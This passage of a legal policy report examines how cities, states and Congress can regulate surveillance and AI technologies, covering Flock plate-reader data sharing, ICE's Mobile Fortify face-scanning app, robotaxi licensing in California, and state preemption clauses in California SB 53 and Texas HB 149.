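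Flock's claim about customer control is therefore only partly right. A department can choose which agencies have access, but it can't control what officers there do with the results. Several departments found out only afterward how much they were sharing. Some had not checked. When UWCHR asked for audit reports, the city of Sedro-Woolley, Washington, said it had never run any.

### Audits and lawsuits

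In August 2025 the Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, announced that an audit had found that CBP had accessed the state's data. Flock announced the same day that it was pausing its federal pilot programs, according to *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies* (2025), a news story reprinted by MCAC, a Maryland intelligence center. The Institute for Justice predicted in *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025) that the pause would do very little to protect people.

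San Francisco's own audit found that its data was still leaking after the city had closed off direct access from other states. Mission Local (2026) reports that the police discovered 299 improper searches over a year. They came through NCRIC, the fusion center that had also run face searches on San Francisco suspects:

1. San Francisco shared its plate data with NCRIC, which state law allows.
2. NCRIC let the Western States Information Network, a federally funded intelligence group in Sacramento, search the data at night.
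3. The group's analysts searched for agencies such as the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Idaho state police.

Flock told Piedmont Exedra (2026) that its system had not failed, because authorized users at a California agency had made the searches. The analysts reportedly did not know that California law barred the searches.

Police said that neither ICE nor its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, was among the agencies. ICE could still have received data from the IRS, which was one of them and had agreed in 2025 to share information with ICE. The police chief, Derrick Lew, cut off NCRIC's access. KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026) reports that Lew could not say which searches had found a car.

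Private lawsuits have produced less. In December 2025 a San Francisco driver sued the city over the cameras and its sharing of plate data with other states, but dropped the case a month later, before the city had responded (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Moore v. City and County of San Francisco*). Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground* counted 23 federal lawsuits against Flock by August 2026. A new class action accuses the company of letting federal and out-of-state police search California data (Richards, *Class action claims Flock shared California drivers' plate data with ICE*, December 3, 2026).

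### The crime-solving case

Police value plate readers because the cameras can find a car quickly even when officers don't know who is driving it. San Francisco police say their network helped cause a "historic drop" in violent and property crime while the department was short-staffed. Flock says its technology has helped reunite more than 2,000 missing people with their families. Both have an interest in the cameras, and a drop in crime after a city installs them doesn't show how much of the drop the cameras caused.

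Individual cases are more convincing. After a shooting at Brown University in Rhode Island in December 2025, plate readers helped police find the suspect's body at a storage facility in New Hampshire. A rule like California's, which keeps plate data within the state, makes ICE's work harder, but it can also hinder searches like this one that cross state lines.

### Cities that canceled

Some cities decided that better settings were not enough. At least 30 localities turned off their Flock cameras or canceled their contracts between the start of 2025 and February 2026, according to the NPR story *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (Michigan Public, 2026). Flock said that new police customers far outnumbered those leaving.

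Police in Flagstaff, Arizona, left Flock's national and statewide lookups, limited sharing to two local agencies, and cut data retention from 30 days to 14. The city council still voted to end the contract. Mayor Becky Daggett had hoped the restrictions would work but concluded that residents no longer trusted Flock.

San Diego's council voted unanimously on November 16, 2026 to end its 2023 Flock contract. City law requires the council to review police surveillance technology every year, which gave opponents a regular chance to force a vote. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that three members who had backed the cameras in 2025 changed sides. Two did so after learning that police had used the cameras to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. The police said their rules allowed this.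 Mayor Todd Gloria had already promised not to veto the decision.

Canceling stops a city's own cameras from adding to the shared database, but drivers still pass cameras owned by other agencies and businesses. San Diego's vote also does not bind the county sheriff. The Markup found that the sheriff's department had searched plate data for CBP or the Border Patrol in 2025.

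## What cities and states can do about federal agents

A city that owns license plate cameras can decide who searches the data, but it has no such control over Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app that ICE and CBP agents use to identify people on the street. The agents use federal phones to compare faces with photos the federal government already holds, so they don't need local cameras or police.

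The anticommandeering rule lets cities and states refuse to help with the app, but intergovernmental immunity almost certainly means they can't ban federal agents from using it.

### How Mobile Fortify works

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes both ICE and CBP, launched Mobile Fortify in spring 2025. A scan works like this:

1. The agent photographs a person's face with a phone.
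2. The app sends the photo to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which looks for a match among photos of people who have entered the United States.
3. If there is no match, the agent can use the phone to capture the person's fingerprints without touching them. The app compares the prints with a DHS database that holds more than 320 million identities.
4. If there is a match, the agent sees details such as the person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation.

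The order of the steps comes from a DHS privacy document, which the Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarizes in *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. Reason's *Facial Recognition* gives the size of the fingerprint database. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* uses the app's user manuals to describe the results agents see.

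Many of the people in these databases are US citizens. According to a legal advisory by Just Futures Law (2026), an immigrant rights group, the app apparently searches photos from programs such as TSA PreCheck, which gives travelers faster airport screening.

The manuals gave the number of photos as 200 million, while Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported more than 1.2 billion in the databases behind the app. The two figures may cover different databases, so they don't show how fast the collection has grown.

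Agents had used the app more than 100,000 times by one estimate, according to a WIRED investigation quoted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*. WIRED also found that DHS had not designed the app to identify people reliably on the street. 404 Media has reported mistakes by the app, including misidentifying one woman twice.

People cannot decline a Mobile Fortify scan, and DHS may keep the photo for 15 years even if the person is a citizen. Federal agencies normally publish a privacy impact assessment, a study of a system's risks, before they collect personal data in a new way. A coalition of advocacy groups objected in a November 2025 letter that ICE had not written one for the app (EPIC, 2025). Privacy officials at CBP and ICE had agreed that the app required an assessment but decided that documents about older systems were enough.

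### The plan to give local police a similar app

Section 287(g) of the Immigration and Nationality Act lets ICE sign agreements with state and local agencies and train their officers to perform some immigration duties under its supervision. Under the "task force" version of these agreements, deputized officers can question people about their immigration status during ordinary police work, such as traffic stops. ICE abandoned that version in 2012 and revived it in 2025.

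*ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) revealed a DHS document about the ICE Task Force Module, a face-scanning app for these officers that more than a thousand agencies could receive. Some local police already had access to it by June 2026 (Michigan Public, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, 2026).

The app compares a face with more than 250 million government records. According to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*, the officer then gets either a message not to detain the person under ICE's authority or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. Federal agents see more than that. Biometric Update thinks the app is Mobile Fortify itself, while Cox describes it as a second app. The shorter responses suggest that local officers at least get a different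 version.

ICE's privacy office acknowledged that officers won't know whether someone is a citizen before scanning them. DHS will keep every photo and the location where the officer took it for 15 years, even if the photo matches no record. Nate Wessler, a lawyer at the ACLU, told Cox that the app would draw local police into immigration decisions they are not trained to make.

By early 2026 ICE had more than 1,300 agreements with over 1,100 agencies to deputize their officers. Because the agreements are voluntary, cities and states have more control over these officers than over ICE's own.

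### Why states can't regulate federal agents

Intergovernmental immunity goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). Maryland taxed the Second Bank of the United States, which Congress had created, and James McCulloch, the cashier of its Baltimore branch, refused to pay. The Supreme Court ruled for McCulloch. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that a state could use a tax to destroy a federal institution, and that people in other states had a stake in the bank but no vote in Maryland.

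The Supreme Court later applied the same reasoning to other kinds of state law. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920) it overturned the conviction of a postal worker who had driven a mail truck without a Maryland license. In *Mayo v. United States* (1943) it stopped Florida from charging inspection fees on fertilizer that the federal government was distributing to farmers.

Courts today hold a state law invalid if it regulates the federal government directly, for example by telling federal officers how to do their jobs, or if it discriminates against that government or the people it deals with, such as its contractors.

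In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Washington State law for discriminating against the federal government. The law made it easier for certain workers at a former nuclear weapons site to claim compensation for illness, but only if they worked for federal contractors. This exposed the federal government to costs that other employers in the state did not face.

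The same rules apply to cities. Two small cities in northern California, Arcata and Eureka, passed ordinances that barred military recruiters from approaching minors. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the cities in *United States v. City of Arcata* (2010). It held that a local law regulating federal conduct is invalid even if it is no stricter than federal law.

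### California's mask ban and identification rule

In September 2025 California passed two laws in response to federal immigration raids, and the Justice Department challenged both in the same lawsuit that November. Courts blocked both laws from applying to federal officers, but for different reasons.

| | Mask ban | Identification rule |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the law | No Secret Police Act (SB 627) | No Vigilantes Act (SB 805) |
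| What it requires | Officers may not hide their faces on duty, with some exceptions | Officers out of uniform must show their agency and a name or badge number, with some exceptions |
| District court, February 2026 | Blocked it as discriminatory | Declined to block it |
| Ninth Circuit, April 22, 2026 | Did not rule on it, because California had not appealed | Blocked it during the appeal, as direct regulation |
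| Source | Welty; *United States v. California* | *United States v. California* |

California's mask ban covered federal and local officers but not the state's own officers. The state defended the exemption by arguing that most of its agencies are specialized and rarely deal with the public (Welty, *Federal Court Enjoins California's Law*). The district judge pointed to the Highway Patrol, whose officers do so all the time, and found that the law probably discriminated against federal officers.

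The judge agreed with California that the mask ban did not regulate the federal government directly. The judge noted that no federal agency requires masks and thought going without one would be a minimal burden.

The district judge reasoned in much the same way about the identification rule and let it stand because the federal government had not shown that its current identification practices were essential to its work.

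The Ninth Circuit disagreed with this approach in *United States v. California* (2026). Judge Bennett wrote that courts consider how much a state law interferes with federal work when the law applies to federal contractors or other private employers, but not when it applies to the federal government itself. California's rule set when federal officers had to identify themselves and made willful violations a misdemeanor, so it was probably invalid however small the burden. The court also declined to weigh the public safety concerns behind the law.

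The April decision is preliminary. The Ninth Circuit found that the federal government was likely to win and blocked enforcement of the rule against federal officers until the appeal ends or the court orders otherwise. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit don't have to follow it.

California could fix the problem the district judge found in its mask ban by extending the ban to state officers. But the revised ban would still regulate how federal agents dress while they enforce federal law, so under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning it would probably fail as direct regulation.

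### Could a state ban federal face scans?

Neither California law deals with facial recognition, so what follows is an inference from the Ninth Circuit's reasoning.

Suppose a state bans all law enforcement officers, including federal agents, from scanning people's faces on the street. The ban would probably pass the discrimination test because it treats state and federal officers alike. But the Ninth Circuit would probably still block it, because it would tell federal agents how to identify people during immigration enforcement, much as the identification rule told them how to identify themselves.

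A state might pass a milder law that allows scans only with the person's consent, or one that requires agents to delete photos of citizens. Such a law would have the same problem even if federal agents could easily comply, because the Ninth Circuit recognizes no exception for small burdens.

A state might do better with a law that applies to everyone. The Ninth Circuit accepted that federal officers may have to follow general rules on conduct that any citizen could engage in, giving the example of a traffic rule on how to turn corners. Anyone with the right app can scan a face, so a state could forbid everyone to scan strangers' faces without their consent and argue that its law is like a traffic rule.

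I think the federal government would still have the better argument. Maryland's licensing law applied to every driver, but the Supreme Court didn't let the state enforce it against a postal worker. Ordinary citizens also can't search federal travel photos to find out whether someone is deportable.

A state could also try to regulate the app's vendor, which DHS lists as NEC, a Japanese technology company. States have more power over federal contractors than over federal agencies, but that power is limited. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the Ninth Circuit ruled against California's ban on private immigration detention centers because the ban would have overridden ICE's decision to rely on them. A law that stopped NEC from supplying the app would probably face the same objection.

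### What cities and states can refuse to do

The Supreme Court applied the anticommandeering rule to police in *Printz v. United States* (1997). A federal gun law required local police chiefs to run background checks on handgun buyers until a national system was ready. Two sheriffs sued and won, even though the checks were temporary and fairly simple.

In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court extended the rule to state legislatures. Congress had forbidden most states to authorize sports betting, and New Jersey wanted to legalize it. The Court held that Congress cannot forbid a state to pass a law, just as it cannot order a state to pass one. Congress can still preempt state law, but only through a statute that regulates private people or companies.

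These cases protect sanctuary policies, which limit how far local officials help with immigration enforcement. The Justice Department sued Illinois, Cook County and Chicago over theirs in February 2025, and Judge Lindsay Jenkins dismissed the case on July 25. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of Illinois*, the dispute centered on Section 1373, a federal law that bars states and cities from restricting what their employees tell federal officials about a person's immigration status.

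Jenkins rejected the federal government's arguments one by one:

- Section 1373 covers only a person's legal classification, and the Illinois laws don't stop employees from sharing that.
- Section 1373 can't preempt state law anyway, because it regulates governments and not private people.
- Federal immigration law gives states the option to share other information. If it required them to, it would break the anticommandeering rule.
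- The policies don't discriminate against the federal government, because no state agency does the same work and gets better treatment.

The Justice Department appealed in October 2025, and the case was still pending in July 2026 before the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Illinois.

However, the Second Circuit upheld Section 1373 in *City of New York v. United States* (1999), reasoning that Congress may stop a city from forbidding its employees to cooperate voluntarily. *Murphy* weakened that reasoning by treating a federal ban on passing a law as commandeering too. The older decision still matters in the Second Circuit, which includes Rochester, New York, another city that the Justice Department sued over its sanctuary policies in 2025.

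If Jenkins's reading is right, a city can forbid its staff to send ICE a photo of someone's face, since a photo doesn't show immigration status. It can also forbid its officers to hold people for agents to scan.

Withholding data has less effect on Mobile Fortify than on license plate searches. Most of the plate data comes from local cameras, but the app relies mainly on photos that federal agencies collected at airports and borders or through visa applications. The app's user manuals also mention state law enforcement databases, so a state may be able to keep some of its records out of the search.

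The right to withhold data also has limits. The Court did not decide in *Printz* whether Congress may require states simply to hand over information. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), it upheld a federal privacy law that restricts how states disclose drivers' records, partly because the law also applied to private companies that resell them. The federal government can attach conditions to grants as well.

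A city that does more than withhold its own help can violate intergovernmental immunity. King County, Washington, tried to stop private companies at its airport from servicing ICE's charter flights, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against it in *United States v. King County* (2024). The county could keep its own employees from helping ICE, but it could not use its airport leases to stop private companies from doing so.

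### Example: one face scan by three officers

In a city that bans its own departments from using facial recognition, an officer might still photograph a man at a bus stop and run the photo through a facial recognition app. The city's options depend on who the officer works for.

If the officer works for the city and has no federal powers, the ban applies and the city can discipline the officer. Under an ordinance like San Francisco's, the man can also give notice of the violation and sue if the city doesn't correct it.

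If the officer is deputized, the answer depends on which agency employs them. The city's ban doesn't bind a county sheriff's deputy, so the man would need a county or state law. The answer is less clear for a city officer. The 287(g) statute lets deputized officers act only "to the extent consistent with State and local law", which suggests the ban still applies. But the officer could reply that they were working under ICE's supervision, and that the statute treats deputized officers as federal for some purposes, including civil lawsuits.

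The city can end its agreement with ICE without winning that argument. States can forbid such agreements altogether, as California and Illinois do, so local police there should have no deputized officers to use the app.

If the officer is an ICE agent, the ban doesn't apply, and a court would probably refuse to enforce a ban that did. The city can tell its police not to assist, but the agent can do the scan without them. The agent may also learn more about the man than a deputized officer would.

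In the last two cases, DHS may keep the man's photo for 15 years. The city can't make it delete the photo, even if he is a citizen.

### Lawsuits against federal agencies

States and cities can't apply their own rules to federal agents, but they can sue if they think the agents are breaking federal law. Illinois and Chicago sued on January 12, 2026, after Operation Midway Blitz, a large immigration enforcement campaign in the Chicago area. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*, their main claims were that the campaign violated the Tenth Amendment, that Congress had not authorized it, and that it broke the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful or arbitrary decisions by federal agencies.

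The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) alleges that federal agents carried out what it calls the "Biometric Scanning Policy" in Illinois and that the policy injured both the state and the city.

Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case on November 30, 2026, without deciding whether the scans were legal. Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026) reports that Illinois and Chicago had not established standing, the right to bring the suit. Many agents had left before the state and city sued, so the risk of future harm was too speculative. Ellis wrote that the court did not condone the administration's actions. She gave the plaintiffs until February 1 to file a narrower complaint and advised them to focus on policies that affect them directly and that agents are actively enforcing.

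Face scans might fit that advice better than the wider campaign does, if agents still use the app in Illinois. But a scan mainly harms the person scanned, so the state would have to show how it harms Illinois itself. The missing privacy assessment may not help the state much either. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, threw out a suit by EPIC over privacy assessments for a planned census question, because the group could not show harm to itself or its members.

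Illinois has also tried to make it easier for individuals to sue. A law that took effect in December 2025 lets people seek damages from anyone who violates their constitutional rights during civil immigration enforcement. The Justice Department sued that month to block it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on this case, the second named *United States v. State of Illinois*, records that on August 19, 2026, Judge David Dugan refused to dismiss it. Written arguments will continue until March 2027.

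Unlike California's identification rule, the Illinois law doesn't create new rules for federal agents, who already have to obey the Constitution. The law's weakness is that it singles out civil immigration enforcement, which is mainly federal work. The Justice Department argues that this is discrimination.

State prosecutors can sometimes charge federal officers with crimes, but the officers have strong protection. In *Clifton v. Cox* (1977), the Ninth Circuit asked whether the officer's conduct was "necessary and proper under the circumstances". A prosecution over a face scan that the officer's agency had approved would probably fail.

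### What Congress can do

Congress could ban Mobile Fortify, require a warrant to use it, shorten the 15-year retention period, or refuse to fund it. Members have introduced bills to restrict or ban facial recognition by ICE and CBP, and senators including Ed Markey, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley have asked ICE to stop using the app.

Congress can also let states regulate federal agencies. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Kentucky could not require federal facilities to get state air pollution permits, because Congress had not clearly agreed to it. The next year Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make federal facilities follow state permit rules. Congress could pass a similar law for face scans, which would make state limits apply to ICE agents.

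## When a state overrides its own cities

States can't regulate federal agents, but they have wide power over their own cities. A state legislature can usually cancel a city's AI rule in one of three main ways.

The simplest way for a state to override its cities is to pass a statute that expressly bars local rules on a subject. California and Texas both passed such statutes for AI in 2025.

A state can also displace local rules without a clause expressly barring them, by regulating a subject so thoroughly that cities have no room to add rules. Lawyers call this field preemption, and a city may not learn that it applies until someone sues. In California, a local ordinance is invalid if it duplicates or contradicts state law, or if it enters a field that state law fully occupies.

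In the third case, a state agency decides who gets a license to run a service. A city then generally can't require a second license, and its only formal role may be to file comments. California regulates driverless taxis this way.

Home rule gives cities limited protection. California's constitution lets cities with their own charters control "municipal affairs" even when state statutes conflict, but courts decide what counts as municipal, and a matter of concern to the whole state usually doesn't. The constitution lists a city's police force among those affairs, so San Francisco has a stronger claim to choose its own police's software than to regulate a company's cars. In Texas, a home rule city can't pass an ordinance inconsistent with state law. The legislature can override cities with one plain sentence, as long as it makes its intent unmistakably clear, which Texas courts expect.

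### San Francisco's robotaxis

Two state agencies license driverless taxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars are safe enough for public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers in them and charge fares.

In December 2022 Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, asked the commission for permission to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. The city did not oppose the service itself, but the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) and other city bodies objected to a blanket approval that would let Waymo later add cars, hours and areas "without judgment from San Francisco", as SFMTA put it. They asked the commission to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleet grow in steps. They had documented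 driverless cars blocking traffic, although most of those cars were not Waymo's.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) gave San Francisco's objections little weight. Under the commission's rules, a protest can't reopen an earlier order or rely purely on policy objections, so staff treated the city's protest as an ordinary comment. The commission declined to limit hours or fleet size because the DMV had already approved Waymo's operating area. It found the city's incident reports concerning, but called them "anecdotes" that were not robust enough to change the result.

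Los Angeles's transportation department went further, asking the commission to declare that cities could issue permits for driverless cars and decide how many could operate and where. The commission answered that state law gave it the authority to regulate passenger carriers and that it would not delegate that authority.

The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that the commission responded to complaints about lost local control by pointing out that cities could still enforce traffic laws. But ticketing individual violations after they happen doesn't let a city limit the number of cars downtown at rush hour, which was one of San Francisco's main worries.

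On August 10, 2023, the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for driverless rides at any hour, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). San Francisco asked the commission to put the approvals on hold. In December its city attorney, David Chiu, sued to have Waymo's permit revoked. The lawsuit, quoted by The Robot Report, cited hundreds of safety incidents, including interference with first responders.

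### Why the city lost in court

A California appeals court ruled against San Francisco on January 14, 2025. According to Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, the court presumed that the California Public Utilities Commission's findings were correct and would reverse the agency's decision only if "no reasonable person" could have reached it.

The city mainly argued that the commission had considered the safety of passengers but not of the wider public. The court found it reasonable for the commission to leave road safety to the DMV, which knew far more about it. The commission had made that choice in a 2020 decision on driverless taxis in general, more than two years before the city objected to Waymo's permit. Nobody, including San Francisco, had challenged the 2020 decision.

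San Francisco also argued that driverless cars crashed more often than human drivers. The judges rejected its figure as an "extrapolated number" based on limited data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025). The city had complained in 2023 that companies' confidentiality claims kept much of the operating data from the public, so it could not easily produce a better figure.

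San Francisco sued as an outsider challenging a state permit and had to show that the state agency had acted unreasonably. None of the arguments Perkins Coie describes relied on home rule.

### Bills to give cities a say

SB 915, a 2024 bill by State Senator Dave Cortese, a Democrat from San Jose, would have let cities of at least 250,000 people regulate robotaxis first and let smaller neighbors copy their ordinances. According to Government Technology's *Robotaxis Escape Local Regulation in California*, an Assembly committee wrote in its analysis that the bill would create "unnecessary local control" and might encourage cities to fine the cars for revenue. Cortese withdrew the bill, saying the committee's proposed amendments would have gutted it.

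His 2026 bill, SB 1246, was more modest, setting statewide standards for the remote workers who assist driverless cars. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), it requires these workers to be in the United States and hold a California driver's license, and it requires at least one worker for every three passenger cars. The service workers' union SEIU 1021 adds, in *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer*, that cities could fine companies whose cars interfere with first responders.

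The bill passed the legislature and went to Governor Gavin Newsom, as Cortese's office announced in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor*. If Newsom signs it, the bill would let cities fine companies but not license them.

### The position in 2026

On August 14, 2026, the commission approved Waymo service in the rest of the Bay Area, in Sacramento, and in Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. The DMV had approved the same areas the year before, according to Maxwell's *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (2026).

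Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state's transportation secretary for tougher rules during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). The city's transportation agency has also filed comments in the commission's new robotaxi rulemaking, which began in August 2025. In San Diego, local transportation officials were still calling for more local control in November, after a ban on Waymo cars on California freeways and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026).

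Santa Monica used a power that the state's licenses had not clearly removed. It sued Waymo, arguing that the noise, lights and traffic at two lots where the cars charge overnight were a public nuisance. On July 27, a trial court found that the city would probably win and stopped overnight operations at the lots. The City of Santa Monica's *Court of Appeal Temporarily Stays Waymo Injunction* (2026) reports that an appeals court put that order on hold on August 14 without deciding who was right. The lawsuit is about Waymo's use of the two lots, so even a final win would not let Santa Monica limit the cars on its streets.

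### The clauses in California and Texas

California's clause is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which covers frontier developers, and Texas's is in the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a general AI act. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives SB 53's effective date, which is the same as H.B. 149's, but the two laws take away very different amounts of local power.

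| | California (SB 53) | Texas (HB 149) |
|---|---|---|
| Local measures it cancels | Any rule, regulation, code, ordinance or other law | Any ordinance, resolution, rule or other regulation |
| Subject | Only measures "specifically related" to how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk | The use of AI systems |
| When the local measure was adopted | On or after January 1, 2025 | Any date |
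| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 |
| Source | California Legislature; Goodwin | Texas Legislature |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI model helping to make a biological weapon. The law bars San Francisco from requiring OpenAI, which has its headquarters there, to pass a city inspection for that risk. The city can still ban facial recognition by its police, because that ban has nothing to do with frontier developers or catastrophes. The law also cancels any local rule of the barred kind adopted in the nine months before Newsom signed it, but not older ones.

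HB 149 defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. That definition covers chatbots, hiring software and facial recognition. But the law forbids relatively little. It mainly bans intentional misuse, such as designing AI to encourage suicide, and "social scoring" of people by governments. Only the state attorney general can sue under it, and only after giving the violator 60 days to fix the problem.

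The clause could even reach Austin's 2020 resolution against facial recognition by city employees, adopted long before HB 149. Read literally, the clause's phrase "regarding the use of artificial intelligence systems" describes that resolution. Austin could reply that instructions to its own staff are management, not regulation, and that the legislature did not clearly intend to control them.

If Austin lost that argument, the state's limit would be a weak substitute. HB 149 restricts how governments use AI to identify people from biometric data, but its definition excludes data generated from photographs, and police facial recognition usually starts with a photograph. The law also restricts identifying people with images gathered from the internet without their consent, but only if the gathering would violate a legal right.

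HB 149 also loosened Texas's rule that businesses need consent to capture people's biometric identifiers. The rule no longer applies to AI systems that a company uses to prevent or detect illegal activity. A store that scans faces to catch shoplifters could rely on that exception, and a Texas city that tried to stop the scans would face the preemption clause.

### Face scans by businesses in New York

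Erie County, New York, which includes Buffalo, bars businesses from collecting, storing, using or selling their customers' biometric information. A Texas city probably couldn't pass such a law. The county legislature passed the ban 7 to 3, making Erie the first county in the state to have one, according to WKBW's *Erie County bans businesses from collecting, storing or selling customers' biometric data*. County Executive Mark Poloncarz signed it in May 2026, and it took effect on June 5.

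Erie County's *Biometrics Transparency and Privacy Act* (2026) sets out what a business that already holds such data must do:

1. Within 30 days of the law taking effect, tell the county how much data it has and how it will destroy it.
2. Post that notice in the store.
3. Within 30 days of notifying the county, certify that it has destroyed the data.

Violations can cost $1,000 to $5,000 a day.

The idea spread to Erie County from New York City, which has required businesses to post signs about biometric collection since 2021. In early 2026, signs at the city's Wegmans supermarkets revealed that the chain was scanning faces. Wegmans did not answer when a Buffalo news outlet asked about its local stores. Next City's *Retailers are collecting your biometrics. Some local governments are fighting back* (2026) reports that Lawrence Dupre, a county legislator, first wrote a bill modeled on the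 city's sign rule, but switched to a ban after deciding that a sign requirement would only give businesses permission to collect the data.

New York City may follow Erie. A bill sponsored by council member Shahana Hanif would stop stores, arenas and other businesses open to the public from using face, voice or fingerprint recognition to identify customers. Customers could sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation. By August 14, 2026, 28 of the council's 51 members had sponsored the bill and Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration supported it, but Speaker Julie Menin had not endorsed it (Lane, *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*, 2026). A separate bill would ban facial recognition in private residences (Guerrero, *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition*, 2026).

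The New York legislature could override either measure by passing a general law, which the state constitution allows. Retailers that lose in Buffalo or New York City can therefore still lobby in Albany, the state capital. Some already defend the scans as protection against theft. Fairway, a New York grocery chain, says repeat shoplifters raise prices for everyone.

### Uniform state rules or local control

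Jeff Farrah, who heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, argued that Cortese's 2024 bill could have left companies with different rules in neighboring cities (Government Technology). Different rules would be a serious problem for a robotaxi, which may cross several city limits in one trip. His argument supports SB 53's clause even more strongly, because a developer can't train a different model for each city.

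The argument is much weaker for a grocery store, which stays in one place. Wegmans can turn off face scanning in Buffalo and leave it on elsewhere. HB 149's clause removes local rules even where differences between cities would cause companies little trouble.

Supporters of local control stress that cities deal with the consequences. Damon Conklin of the League of California Cities points out that companies did not have to send anyone to the scene when their cars broke down or blocked a road, which could leave the problem to local emergency crews (Conklin, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, 2026). Cortese said local officials were "best equipped" to set reasonable safety precautions. Local governments can also act sooner than a legislature, as Erie County did, and other places can see how a rule works before copying it.

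Local officials don't always have the expertise, though. Even the state commission left road safety to the DMV, and the court in San Francisco's case accepted this partly because the DMV knew far more about it than the commission did. A reasonable division would leave vehicle safety to the state and let cities manage where and when the cars stop, wait and charge. The commission rejected something close to this when it refused Los Angeles's request.

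State politicians who want uniform rules across their cities often oppose uniform rules from Washington. Cortese has promised that California "will not hand over its authority" over driverless cars to the federal government. Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149, which bans local AI rules, while Congress was considering a ten-year freeze on state and local AI laws. He explained in his signing message that he was going ahead because it was unclear what would end up in federal law.

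## When federal law displaces a state AI law

Congress could override state AI laws much as states override city laws, but it has not. The Trump administration has instead tried to weaken state AI laws using existing federal statutes and federal money.

When someone argues that federal law preempts a state law, a court works through these questions:

1. Is there a valid federal law on the subject? It can be a statute, or a regulation that Congress authorized an agency to make. Without one, nothing preempts the state law.
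2. Does the federal law contain a clause that bars state laws like this one? This is express preemption.
3. Does federal law occupy the whole field, as state law can do to displace a city's rules? This is field preemption.
4. Does the state law require something that federal law forbids, so that no one can obey both? This is impossibility preemption.
5. Does the state law get in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve? This is obstacle preemption. Lawyers group it with impossibility under the name conflict preemption.

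Courts start by assuming that Congress did not mean to displace state law in areas that states have traditionally regulated, such as health and safety. In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), the Supreme Court said it would find preemption in such areas only if it was the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress". This presumption against preemption has weakened since. In a 2016 case about Puerto Rico's debts, the Court declined to apply it to a statute with an express preemption clause and relied on the clause's wording instead.

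### Express and field preemption

Express preemption depends on the federal statute's wording. A 1969 statute barred states from imposing requirements "based on smoking and health" on the advertising of properly labeled cigarettes. The Supreme Court applied that clause in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), a suit against cigarette companies over a smoker's death from lung cancer. It held that the clause blocked claims that the advertisements should have carried stronger warnings, but not claims that the companies had lied or broken their own promises.

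Congress can also write exceptions into such a clause. The Clean Air Act bars states from setting emission standards for new cars but lets California ask for a waiver.

The Supreme Court applied field preemption in *Arizona v. United States* (2012). Arizona had made it a state crime for foreign nationals to be without the registration papers that federal law requires. Congress had already created a complete registration system, so the Court held that Arizona could not add its own penalty, even for breaking the same rule. Field preemption is hard to argue for AI because Congress has created no comparable system for regulating it.

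### Conflict preemption

Arizona had also made it a crime for unauthorized immigrants to work. In 1986 Congress had decided to punish employers who hire such workers, but not to make the work itself a crime. Arizona shared Congress's goal of reducing illegal employment, but the Court found that criminal penalties for workers would upset the balance Congress had chosen, and it struck down the provision as an obstacle to federal law.

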